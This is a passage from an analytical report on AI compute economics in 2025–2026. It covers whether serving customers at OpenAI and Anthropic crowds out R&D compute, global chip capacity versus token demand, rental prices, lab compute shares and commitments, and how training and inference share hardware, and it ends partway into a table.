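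The available figures can't show whether serving customers slowed the growth of R&D compute. If OpenAI had kept R&D at 74% of its compute in 2025, it would have spent about $12 billion on R&D compute instead of $8 billion. But the $4 billion difference is a loss to R&D only if OpenAI could have afforded the same total compute with fewer customers, and customers paid it $13 billion that year. A serious slowdown up to June 2026 is less likely at Anthropic, where compute for purposes other than serving customers rose fivefold.

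There is no sign of an absolute decline in R&D compute at either company. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to between $8 billion and $13 billion in 2025. Each dollar also bought more computing power, so computing power grew faster than spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in 2025. If the share going to R&D fell from 74% to 50%, R&D still had about 2.7 times as much computing power as before. These figures cover half-years and years, so they could show R&D compute growing quickly even if a lab took chips from its researchers for a few weeks, as OpenAI did in March 2025.

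## Whether compute is scarce enough to force a choice

OpenAI and Anthropic were able to increase R&D compute while serving far more customers because they kept getting more chips. Whether they can keep doing so depends on how fast the world's chip supply grows compared with demand, and how much of it a single lab can buy.

### What the world's chips can produce

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a second the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate if they did nothing but serve Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The estimate covered the 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s sold by the end of 2025, connected in racks of 72. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate required that each user receive at least 35 tokens a second.

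A rack handles each request in two stages. It processes all the input tokens in parallel, which mostly takes calculation, and then generates the output one token at a time, which mostly takes reading from memory. Calculation and reading can overlap, so the total time is roughly the longer of the two. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and B users at once, Epoch AI's figures for a GB200 rack are:

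calculation time = 1.5 × B milliseconds

reading time = 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The rack spends nearly all of the 869 milliseconds reading the model's parameters, once for each of the thousand output tokens. With 100 users, it takes 919 milliseconds to produce 100,000 tokens, or about 109,000 a second. With 869 users, reading and computation each take 1.3 seconds, and the rack produces 667,000 tokens a second. Adding users beyond that point only makes each of them wait longer. Epoch AI also allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. This helps as long as reading is the bottleneck.

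Real racks are slower than these formulas imply. Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 benchmark runs from SemiAnalysis's public database. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6. The formulas fit the runs best when chips are assumed to reach 65% of their rated calculation speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and to lose another five milliseconds on every token. This correction lowered the estimate per rack from about 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The corrected figure is still an extrapolation, because the fastest runs in the database used systems much smaller than a full rack.

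For all the racks together, the estimates are:

| Input and output tokens per request | Kind of use | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | General | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | Typical coding agent | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | Long agent sessions | 500 million |

Capacity depends heavily on context length. When requests have 16 times as much input, the chips produce one-fortieth as much output. Capacity is growing quickly because companies are installing more chips and each generation is better. The installed chips' total calculation speed is growing 3.4-fold a year and their memory speed 4.1-fold. Epoch AI uses the lower rate for overall capacity, since whichever grows more slowly eventually sets the limit.

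### Demand for tokens

Epoch AI estimates that demand at current prices is between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second and is growing about tenfold a year. It thinks a compute crunch, in which demand at current prices exceeds what installed chips can supply, is probably near.

The demand range comes from a thought experiment about software engineers. There are about 30 million in the world, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers used AI every day. Meta's employees were each using around a million output tokens a day. Some engineers at Apple could reportedly spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If every engineer who uses AI daily used as much as Meta's employees, they would need roughly 200 million tokens a second, or 4 billion at Apple's spending limit.

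Traffic was far below capacity. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. That count probably includes input. If there are eight input tokens for each output token, providers would be generating about 570 million output tokens a second, less than 3% of the 20 billion that the chips could produce in general use.

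The chips could have met even the demand for 4 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI converted Apple's $300 into tokens by assuming 25 input tokens for every output token, and at that ratio the chips can produce 6 billion a second. They would fall short only if the engineers' agents worked with much longer contexts, but $300 would then buy fewer output tokens, so demand would be lower too.

The growth rates are more worrying than the current levels. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply rises about 2.9-fold each year. If demand starts at 4 billion and supply at 6 billion, demand would overtake supply in under five months. If demand starts at 200 million instead, it would take a little over three years. Reserving half the chips for R&D would make either date about eight months earlier. Including the other 60% of the world's computing power would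 make either date about ten months later, if it served models equally well.

The tenfold rate is doubtful because it is based on the number of tokens that Google and the industry as a whole process, and outsiders don't know how large the models behind those tokens are. Many of Google's tokens are probably in short search summaries, which a small model can write with a fraction of the compute. If small models account for most of the growth, demand for compute is growing much more slowly than demand for tokens. But the best closed models may need more compute per token than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI guesses that Kimi is significantly smaller.

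Falling prices have also contributed to the growth. When GPT-4o came out, it cost between a quarter and a sixth as much as GPT-4, and some of the new use since then has been a response to cheaper tokens. That part of the growth would slow if a shortage raised prices. More efficient models lower demand for compute by using less of it for existing work, but raise demand by making new kinds of work worth paying for.

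### Shortage and surplus in 2026

Chips were hard to get in the spring. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a search for as few as 64 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, and half the providers had none left. Some renters were subletting parts of their clusters, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. By May, rental prices had risen about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

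Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and rewarded them for working at other times. Such limits show that a lab can't meet demand at the busiest time of day, but not that it has taken chips away from research. If demand drops at night, the lab may even have chips to spare then.

Executives also complained of a shortage. OpenAI's memo called compute a product constraint, but the memo was part of a pitch to investors. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to prospective shareholders that "the market for compute is intensely competitive". Anthropic added that its cloud suppliers, which also compete with it, could put their own needs first. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, so the $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent on expensive short-term compute in the third quarter is better evidence of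 a shortage.

In the autumn, chip rents rose while token prices fell. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives two price series for the hourly rent of an Nvidia B200 chip. The rent rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in the three months to early December according to the index provider Ornn, and from $5.52 to $6.62 according to SemiAnalysis. Prices for Anthropic's tokens fell 49% from late August, according to figures in a November newsletter by Parekh. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

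A lab that is turning away many customers has little reason to halve its prices. The cuts suggest that by autumn the labs were competing for customers more than rationing access, perhaps because they had found ways to serve models with less compute. Phillips adds that use of AI has surged while spending on it has slowed sharply. The slowdown is greatest among companies that use AI most, according to Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, which tracks business spending.

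By late November, some sellers had chips they couldn't find customers for. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply over the previous few weeks. SpaceX cut its asking price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers already paid. Parekh reports that Ornn's index had fallen from recent peaks by 24% for the B300, 16% for the H200 and about 9% for the B200.

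*Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) gives more details of The Information's December report on developers with spare servers. One broker said that a well-known startup was reselling compute even though it earned tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business. Another broker expected companies to rent out their chips whenever they weren't training a model. McKay also notes that prices for multi-year rental contracts have fallen considerably.

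This is weak evidence of a surplus at the frontier, because the sellers are startups that misjudged their needs and frontier labs are among the buyers. Some of the new supply also came from new US rules that stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, so those chips need other customers. Сизов quotes the head of one cloud company, who estimates that about a gigawatt could return to the market as a result and doesn't expect it to cause a serious glut. A gigawatt is a little over half of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

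Rents are also falling from a very high level. SpaceX is offering H200 chips for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, compared with a market price of $6.53. Denain and Wu assumed between $1.50 and $3 for chips of the same generation when they estimated OpenAI's training costs in 2024. Chips normally lose value as they age, so a price of $5 for an old chip still indicates scarcity. However, the price indexes mostly cover small specialized cloud companies. McKay points out that the largest cloud companies, which buy most of the chips, may be in a different position.

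### How one lab can outgrow the world

A single lab can escape a shortage by outbidding other users for chips, but the world as a whole can't. How much this limits other users' growth depends on the lab's share of the world's compute. Suppose a lab has 12 of the world's 100 units, and chipmakers increase the total to 300 in a year. The lab can quadruple its compute to 48 units, and everyone else still goes from 88 to 252, almost three times as much. If the lab had started with 60 units, quadrupling them would take 240 of the 300, and everyone else would go from 40 to 60, an increase of only 50%.

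The frontier labs are still closer to the small lab in this example. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five developers had for all purposes at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total rated speed. The last column divides each estimate by 16 million, Epoch AI's figure for the chips in operation worldwide.

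| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the world's |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five labs had about 38% of the world's AI compute. The 16 million figure is based on the assumption that chips start work about three months after they are sold. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running and the five labs' share was 51%. Epoch AI's conclusion that the labs probably used less than half therefore depends partly on the assumed delay.

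OpenAI's figure is the best supported, because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centers. That capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Computing power grew faster because newer chips do more calculations per watt. It roughly quadrupled each year, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 and then 1.74 million. These figures leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which might add about 25%.

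Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but around half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and serves Gemini models to companies. Meta needs many of its chips to choose which posts and ads people see.

The labs have room to expand into the remaining compute. According to Epoch AI, it probably goes to smaller developers, companies that run open models, recommendation systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 while OpenAI's quadrupled, so OpenAI's share was already growing.

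A lab can also run short of compute when the world has enough. Anthropic limited its customers' use in 2026, although the world's traffic would have occupied only a small part of the world capacity Epoch AI estimated. Other companies owned the remaining chips or had them under contract, so Anthropic had to find an owner willing to give some up.

### Renting from a rival

SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, the developer of the Grok models, owned two large data centers in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, or half the compute that Epoch AI estimates xAI had at the end of 2025.

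*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports one reason a developer would rent compute to a competitor. Delays on the links and mismatched chips made it hard for SpaceX to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers, and it couldn't make the site work for Grok. The chips were therefore worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX, which kept the option of taking them back for its own models.

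Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX grew quickly. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the rent at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity in December. That is nearly as much as Anthropic's whole compute bill in the third quarter, which averaged $3.3 billion a month. Google pays SpaceX another $920 million a month under a contract that runs until June 2029, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026).

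Anthropic seems to regard this capacity as a stopgap. Its executives told analysts in November that the agreement wouldn't continue beyond the middle of 2027, and SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic may not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, disputes this, saying Anthropic told him it would very probably want much more capacity. Both companies have reasons to make these claims before a renewal, since Anthropic wants a lower rent and SpaceX wants to look fully booked.

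Anthropic's researchers and customers gained chips that SpaceX could otherwise have used for Grok. Demand for Anthropic's models may therefore have left SpaceX with less compute for training, although SpaceX had struggled to train on those chips.

### Anthropic's commitments

Published totals for Anthropic's future spending on compute range from $276 billion to $901 billion because they come from successive versions of its listing documents and include different contracts.

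| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Amendment reported on 2 November | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| At least $518 billion | Confidential draft, reported in September | Infrastructure from six partners over about ten years |
| $542–567 billion | Public filing of 26 October | $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 or 2027, and $125–150 billion starting between 2028 and 2031 |
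| $900.9 billion | Amendment of 10 November | Purchases and leases, mostly for compute, until 2045 |

The smallest figure, $276 billion, is the firmest because Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as the suppliers deliver (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The $518 billion figure comes from a draft seen by Reuters, whose account appears in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Forlini's figure is a range because the price of the later contracts isn't fixed. The largest total, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), covers a longer period and includes leases. Around the end of September, Anthropic began leasing equipment in data centers that partners will run for it, under a programme it calls Anthropic Direct.

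The SpaceX contract alone has three different totals. At the original rent, Anthropic would pay at least $42.5 billion by May 2029, not counting the first two months, when it paid a reduced rate. 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) gives a ceiling of $84.5 billion, taken from the September draft. Further agreements had raised the ceiling to $120.5 billion by November. But from early 2027 Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice, so it will be committed to only about three months' rent, or $9 billion.

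The payments due soon matter more to the choice between research and customers than any of these totals. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's compute cost about $22 billion in the previous twelve months, so it has already arranged for its spending to more than triple. It may spend even more, because the $70.7 billion might not include all the rent under a contract it can cancel.

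The contracts provide for much slower growth after that. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030. That averages $117 billion to $139 billion a year from October 2027, depending on whether the total includes the first $70.7 billion, which is at most twice the first year's amount. Anthropic will presumably sign more contracts, but it hasn't yet secured the chips for another tripling.

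### How long the room could last

Epoch AI illustrates the limit by supposing that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching around 80% within five.

If the other frontier labs grow equally fast, the world's supply of compute will limit their growth sooner. The five labs together had 38% of that supply at the end of 2025 and would reach 80% by the middle of 2028. After that, they couldn't keep growing faster than the supply for long.

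OpenAI's plans suggest slower growth. The company expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 by the end of the year, its power capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2025, compared with threefold before. If chips keep improving at the same rate, its computing power would grow about 3.3-fold a year, only slightly faster than the world's stock did in 2025. OpenAI's share of the world's computing power would then rise very slowly, and could keep rising well into the 2030s.

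Growth in chip production may also slow. JPMorgan estimates, quoted by Parekh, put AI chip shipments at 10.1 million in 2025, 16.3 million in 2026 (up 61%) and 23.3 million in 2027 (up 43%). The total computing power of newly installed chips grew 2.7-fold in 2025. To repeat that in 2027, the average new chip would have to be almost twice as fast as the average chip sold in 2026.

Chips can't run without electricity, which takes longer to arrange than the chips themselves. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reports that Amazon is allegedly receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month even though some of its sites have no power for them. A lab in that situation can have money and chips and still be short of compute.

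*How AI is powered* (2026), by the advocacy group Better Data Center Project, counts 177 gigawatts of proposed gas plants that would supply data centers directly. Companies are also building 200 gigawatts of fossil-fuel plants for the grid, largely because of data centers. But if OpenAI kept tripling its power capacity each year, it alone would need 154 gigawatts by the end of 2029, most of the proposed direct supply. Many of the proposed plants may also never open. McKay reports that a growing number of Democrats in Congress want to restrict where companies can build data centers, impose a moratorium on building them, or both.

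Money could become the limit after that. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. This spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies leading the construction. Once frontier labs use most of the world's compute, quadrupling their own compute every year would require total spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would pass $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

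Investors are more cautious than they were in the spring. McKay reports that OpenAI first sought $30 billion in its current round of fundraising and is now struggling to raise even $20 billion. Phillips expects higher borrowing costs to make AI more expensive to provide. Both problems make spending less likely to double year after year, but neither stops the data centers that companies have already paid for.

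Labs would still gain compute if their spending stopped rising, because a constant budget buys new chips every year and those chips keep getting better. But their compute would grow much more slowly than it has since 2023, and they could no longer count on the next delivery of chips to provide enough for both customers and researchers.

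## Whether training and serving can use the same chips

If new chips arrive too slowly to satisfy both customers and researchers, a lab can give one group more only by taking chips from the other. Most AI chips can both train models and serve them, but a large pretraining run also needs its chips close together, with very fast links between them. A lab can therefore use a training cluster to serve customers fairly easily, but chips it installed for customers may be of little use for pretraining.

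### What pretraining needs

Pretraining takes too many operations for a small group of chips to finish in time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s running at a quarter of their peak speed. That would take 12 days on 10,000 chips and more than four years on 72. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) lists Alibaba, ByteDance, Google, xAI and Meta as owners of training clusters with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

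The chips also have to stay synchronized. Each one processes a small part of the text and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then combine their results, and none can start the next step until that is done, so slow links would leave thousands of them idle. According to Converge Digest, Amazon connects the Trainium2 chips it provides to Anthropic into groups of 64 that share 6 terabytes of memory, and a second network links the groups across a campus in Indiana.

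Each copy of a model runs on a few dozen chips, and the copies don't exchange data, so serving doesn't need links between thousands of chips. As GovAI points out, a lab can spread the copies over many sites, so it doesn't need a huge supply of electricity in one place.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The two stages of serving put very different loads on a chip, as Epoch AI's calculations for a rack of GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 show. Suppose 100 users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back:

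| Stage | Time spent calculating | Time spent moving data to and from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompts | 100 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| Writing the answers | 50 milliseconds | 918 milliseconds |

The rack fetches the model's parameters from memory only once to read all 800,000 prompt tokens, but a thousand times to write the answers.

In training, as in reading a prompt, the text already exists, so the chips can process many tokens in parallel and spend most of their time calculating.

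A chip with faster memory is therefore better for writing answers, at least with few users. With 100 users, doubling the memory speed would double the rack's output, and doubling the calculation speed would add nothing. With 2,000 users, each fetch of the parameters helps to write 2,000 tokens, so calculation speed limits the output. Doubling it would raise output by about 60%, and faster memory would add nothing.

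Nvidia's newer GB300 has the same memory speed as the GB200 but does calculations with 4-bit numbers 1.5 times as fast. It would generate answers for 100 users no faster than the GB200. It is better for long prompts and large numbers of users, and it has 50% more memory to store their records. It isn't necessarily much better for training, because labs usually train with more precise numbers.

Some operators process prompts and generate output on separate machines. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a test on 12 machines with eight H100 chips each. With prompts of 2,000 tokens, a machine could process 52,300 input tokens a second or generate 22,300 output tokens, so each output token took 2.3 times as much machine time as an input token. Separating the stages also lets an operator buy different chips for each. The chips that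 process prompts would be easier to reuse for training, provided they had fast enough links.

### Specialized chips, older chips and distant sites

Some companies make chips for inference only. Groq's first chip kept a model's parameters in memory on the chip itself, which is very fast but holds only 230 megabytes, so a 500-gigabyte model would need more than 2,000 chips. A lab can't switch such chips from serving customers to pretraining a model, and it can't use its training cluster to relieve a shortage of them unless the model also runs on ordinary chips. This separates the two uses only after the lab has bought its hardware, because inference chips and training chips still compete for the same money and electricity when the lab decides what to order.

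A manufacturer's name for a chip is a poor guide to its use. Fortune (2025) described Amazon's Trainium3 as a training chip and reported that it had more than four times the computing power of its predecessor and nearly four times the memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth matters most for generating answers, so the system improved almost as much for serving as for training. Converge Digest likewise describes Google's Ironwood chip as suitable for both training and serving.

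A lab can use older chips for serving once it no longer wants them for its largest training runs. Flaws in a cluster also matter less for serving than for training. Mismatched chips, one of SpaceX's problems with Colossus 1, are much less of an obstacle when each copy of a model needs only a few dozen chips of the same kind.

When a lab reuses its training chips for serving, the money it spent on training also pays for later serving capacity. GovAI cites an estimate by Amodei that the chips used to train a model could then run millions of copies of it. Suppose a lab trains only on chips it installed in the past year and uses the rest to serve customers. If its stock of chips triples every year, two thirds of them are new and go to training. If growth slows to 20% a year, only a sixth are new, so the lab would have to keep some older chips for training or give training a much smaller share.

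Distance can also prevent a lab from moving capacity between uses. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon includes more inference in Asia and Europe, to serve customers there better, while Amazon remains Anthropic's main provider for training. Chips on another continent can't usefully join a pretraining run in Indiana. But they can run smaller research jobs, and they can free chips in the United States by serving some of the customers who would otherwise use them.

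Software determines how easily work can move between types of chip. Engineers must adapt a model's low-level code to each type and check that the results are still correct. Forlini reports that Anthropic has built a "proprietary orchestration layer" that assigns jobs to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The company told investors that this took years of significant investment. Such software makes a shortage of one type of chip less harmful. It also makes customers and researchers compete more directly for chips, because fewer chips suit only one of them.

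According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic also secures data center space early, under the programme in which it leases its own equipment, but waits to order the chips until its "specific compute needs are more certain". If customer demand exceeds expectations, it can then order chips that suit serving. Researchers would lose capacity that had not yet been installed, and outsiders would not see any chips being reassigned.

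### Idle hours

A lab needs enough serving capacity for its busiest hours, so some of it is idle at other times. Heim wondered whether labs ran experiments at night, and at least two companies have written that they do.

In a text from early 2025, republished by Atlas Cloud, DeepSeek said it used all the machines in its serving system to answer users by day. At night, when there were fewer requests, it moved some of them to research and training. On the day for which DeepSeek gave figures, serving used 278 machines at its peak and about 227 on average, each with eight H800 chips. Other work could therefore use about 18% of the peak serving capacity, averaged over the day.

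Runway, which develops AI video models, does something similar. *Borrowing the Night* (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026) explains that the company's traffic follows the North American day, although it has users around the world. A program reassigns chips to researchers as demand falls and returns them to serving before the morning peak. The engineers used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to decide how many chips to move. Researchers got more chips overnight, and their jobs spent less time waiting throughout the day.

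Research can gain a useful amount of compute by using chips that customers leave idle at night, but research and serving still compete for chips at other hours. If a lab needs half its chips for customers at the peak and its demand varies as DeepSeek's did, using the idle ones raises research's share of the lab's compute from 50% to 59%. If customers need only a quarter of the chips at the peak, research gains less than five percentage points. The gain may be larger or smaller at OpenAI and Anthropic, since their customers live in different places from DeepSeek's and use the models differently.

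Only some research can use chips that are free overnight. A pretraining run that lasts for weeks gains little from chips that return to serving every morning. Short experiments are easier to fit in, especially if they need only a single rack, because the chips within a rack have fast links even in a data center built for serving. Other jobs can run on separate chips and stop without losing much work.

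The idle hours may also become scarcer. Coding agents can work through the night, and Anthropic has rewarded customers for using its models outside peak hours. This extra use brings in revenue and keeps more of the chips busy, but it leaves less time on them for Anthropic's researchers.

### Rollouts, data and research agents

Much R&D consists of inference, so it needs the same hardware as serving. Reinforcement learning is probably the largest example. SemiAnalysis divides a reinforcement learning system into three parts. A generator runs the model to write answers, an environment (such as a set of program tests) checks them, and a trainer uses the results to update the model's parameters. In GRPO, a common method, the generator writes a group of answers to each question, and the trainer reinforces those that score above the group's average.

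Many top labs use as much as 90% of the chips in a reinforcement learning run to generate text, according to a rough figure in a blog post by Gage (2025), who writes for the investment firm Amplify Partners. A model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to generate a token and about 6N to learn from it, so generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations if the trainer learns from every rollout. The 90% figure is still plausible because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for memory, or for the environment to finish a test. The same run could therefore count as mostly training or mostly inference, depending on whether a lab reports operations or chip-hours.

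Rollouts are also easy to move to other machines. In *RLBoost* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues note that rollouts usually take up most of a run's time and that separate copies of the model can produce them independently, whereas the trainer needs closely linked chips. Their system therefore generates rollouts on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at short notice.

The generator can run at a different site from the trainer, even though every copy of the model needs the new parameters after the trainer changes them. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for developers, sends only the parameters that have changed, with an occasional full copy. Over 50 updates, this reduced the data it sent between regions by about 94%, and ordinary network links were fast enough. The drawback is that some rollouts come from a slightly outdated version of the model. Wu and colleagues warn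 that this can make the trained model less accurate, but waiting for every update leaves chips idle.

Engineers are also finding ways to use that idle time. *Minimize idle accelerators* (Lamba and Kamal, 2026) presents Google Cloud software that lets several reinforcement learning jobs take turns on the same chips. Gao, Zhao and colleagues, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, found that serving clusters leave a lot of computing capacity and memory unused, and designed a system that uses it for rollouts when a training run needs more. A lab that did this would reduce the competition between customers and researchers, because it would get more work from the same chips.

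Reinforcement learning has become a larger part of R&D. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis still described labs' spending on it as generally small compared with pretraining. The next month, xAI released Grok 4. According to reports cited by GovAI, xAI used about as much compute for the model's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining. Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that the labs were concentrating on scaling up reinforcement learning. Their main example was OpenAI, which had used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series.

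Labs also use inference to produce synthetic data, which is training data that a model generates. GovAI describes a lab that has a reasoning model write many proofs and programs, tests them, and adds the best to the pretraining data for its next model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, learned entirely from synthetic data. It played 29 million games against itself and ran its model thousands of times to search for good moves, so most of the computation in training a system like this is inference.

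AI agents that write code, run experiments and analyze results for a lab's researchers also need inference. Internal use can be heavy even at a company like Meta, where most staff don't develop models. Mowshowitz sees getting AI to improve AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan. If Anthropic succeeds, agents will use a growing share of its R&D compute.

### How classification changes the inference share

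Toby Ord proposed a way to distinguish these uses in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and developed it in the later report for GovAI. Inference at deployment is the compute a model uses to respond to users' requests. Inference during training is the compute a developer uses to produce outputs that a model then learns from. Rollouts and synthetic data clearly belong to training. Research agents are harder to classify because an agent may produce experimental results but no training data. Their work is still R&D, though, because it helps the lab develop models.

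The distinction can greatly change a lab's apparent inference share. For example, a lab with 100 units of compute might use 27 to serve customers, about Anthropic's share in the first half of 2026. The division of the other 73 units is hypothetical.

| Use | Units | Inference share if the count includes this row and those above |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 27 | 27% |
| Rollouts | 20 | 47% |
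| Synthetic data | 8 | 55% |
| Research agents | 10 | 65% |
| Pretraining, parameter updates and other training | 35 | – |

If the lab moves 15 units from pretraining to rollouts, its inference share by the widest count rises from 65% to 80%, although customers still use 27 units and R&D 73.

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That total includes inference during training, according to GovAI, but not inference for customers. A developer therefore has to distinguish the two for legal purposes, even if both run on the same chips and software.

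Some inference is serving for one lab and R&D for another. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. As far as Anthropic could tell at the time, its chips were serving a customer, but the answers went into a competitor's training data. MiniMax benefited from that inference without using its own chips, so its R&D compute would understate the resources behind its models.

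### Which research is most exposed

It is hardest for a lab to move chips to inference during a pretraining run. Suppose a run needs 50,000 chips for 60 days, and after 30 days the lab takes a fifth of them to serve a surge of users. The remaining 40,000 chips need 37.5 days to finish, and engineers have to redistribute the work among them. The lab would be delaying its next product by more than a week to sell more of the current one. The lab is much more likely to switch the cluster to inference when the run ends, because it can start serving the new model there before researchers begin another run.

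In reinforcement learning, the trainer has some of the same protection, but the generator has very little. A lab could quickly switch the generator's chips to serving customers, since they already run a model and need no special links. The training run would slow down but keep its progress. Still, rollouts for a model due in two months are too valuable for a lab to give up lightly.

The R&D most likely to lose chips to inference is work that can run on serving hardware and that no upcoming release depends on. This includes small experiments, synthetic data for long-term projects, and agents exploring speculative ideas. Agents that help researchers during the day are more at risk than rollouts, because they need chips when customers use the models most. Rollouts and data generation can often run at night instead.

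Work that is easy to displace also benefits most from spare capacity. It can use more chips overnight, run in distant regions, and use newly delivered chips before customers need them, so its compute may rise and fall sharply while pretraining's stays steady. As labs put more of their R&D into reinforcement learning and agents, a larger share of that R&D will run on chips that could serve customers instead.

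## When training compute would shrink, and what forecasts expect

R&D compute shrinks only if customers need more than all the compute a lab adds. Suppose a lab starts the year with one unit of compute and uses a share s of it to serve customers. Over the year its total compute grows by a factor g, and the compute its customers need grows by a factor i. Then:

R&D compute at the start = 1 − s

R&D compute a year later = g − i × s

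R&D compute therefore grows as long as:

i < 1 + (g − 1) ÷ s

The growth in serving compute, i, is the growth in tokens divided by the growth in tokens per unit of compute. If customers use ten times as many tokens and each unit of compute produces twice as many, i is 5.

The limit on i depends heavily on the share of compute that serving takes at the start. For a lab whose compute quadruples, the limit is 13 if serving starts with a quarter of the compute, 7 if it starts with half, and 4.3 if it starts with nine tenths. As that starting share approaches 100%, the limit falls towards g. If serving keeps growing faster than the lab's total compute, R&D's share falls, perhaps for years, before the amount of compute it gets starts to shrink. If serving grows more slowly than the total, R&D's share rises.

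### If efficiency doubles or triples

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the supply of compute was growing 3.4-fold a year and the number of tokens tenfold. If a lab's compute grows as fast as the supply and starts evenly split between training and inference, roughly as OpenAI's was in 2025, its training compute shrinks in the first year only if its inference compute grows more than 5.8-fold.

If tokens per unit of compute triple every year, i is 3.3 and the split between R&D and inference barely changes. R&D compute grows about 3.5-fold a year and makes up 52% of the total after two years.

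If efficiency only doubles, i is 5, which is still below the limit. R&D compute therefore grows 1.8-fold in the first year, but its share of the lab's compute drops to about 26%. By the end of the second year, customers would need 12.5 units of compute, but the lab would have only 11.6 in total. With steady growth, R&D compute would peak after about 13 months and reach zero about nine months later.

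The table repeats the calculation for labs that grow faster or more slowly, always with tenfold growth in tokens.

| Lab's compute growth | Growth in tokens per unit of compute | R&D compute, year 1 | R&D share after year 1 | R&D compute, year 2 | R&D share after year 2 |
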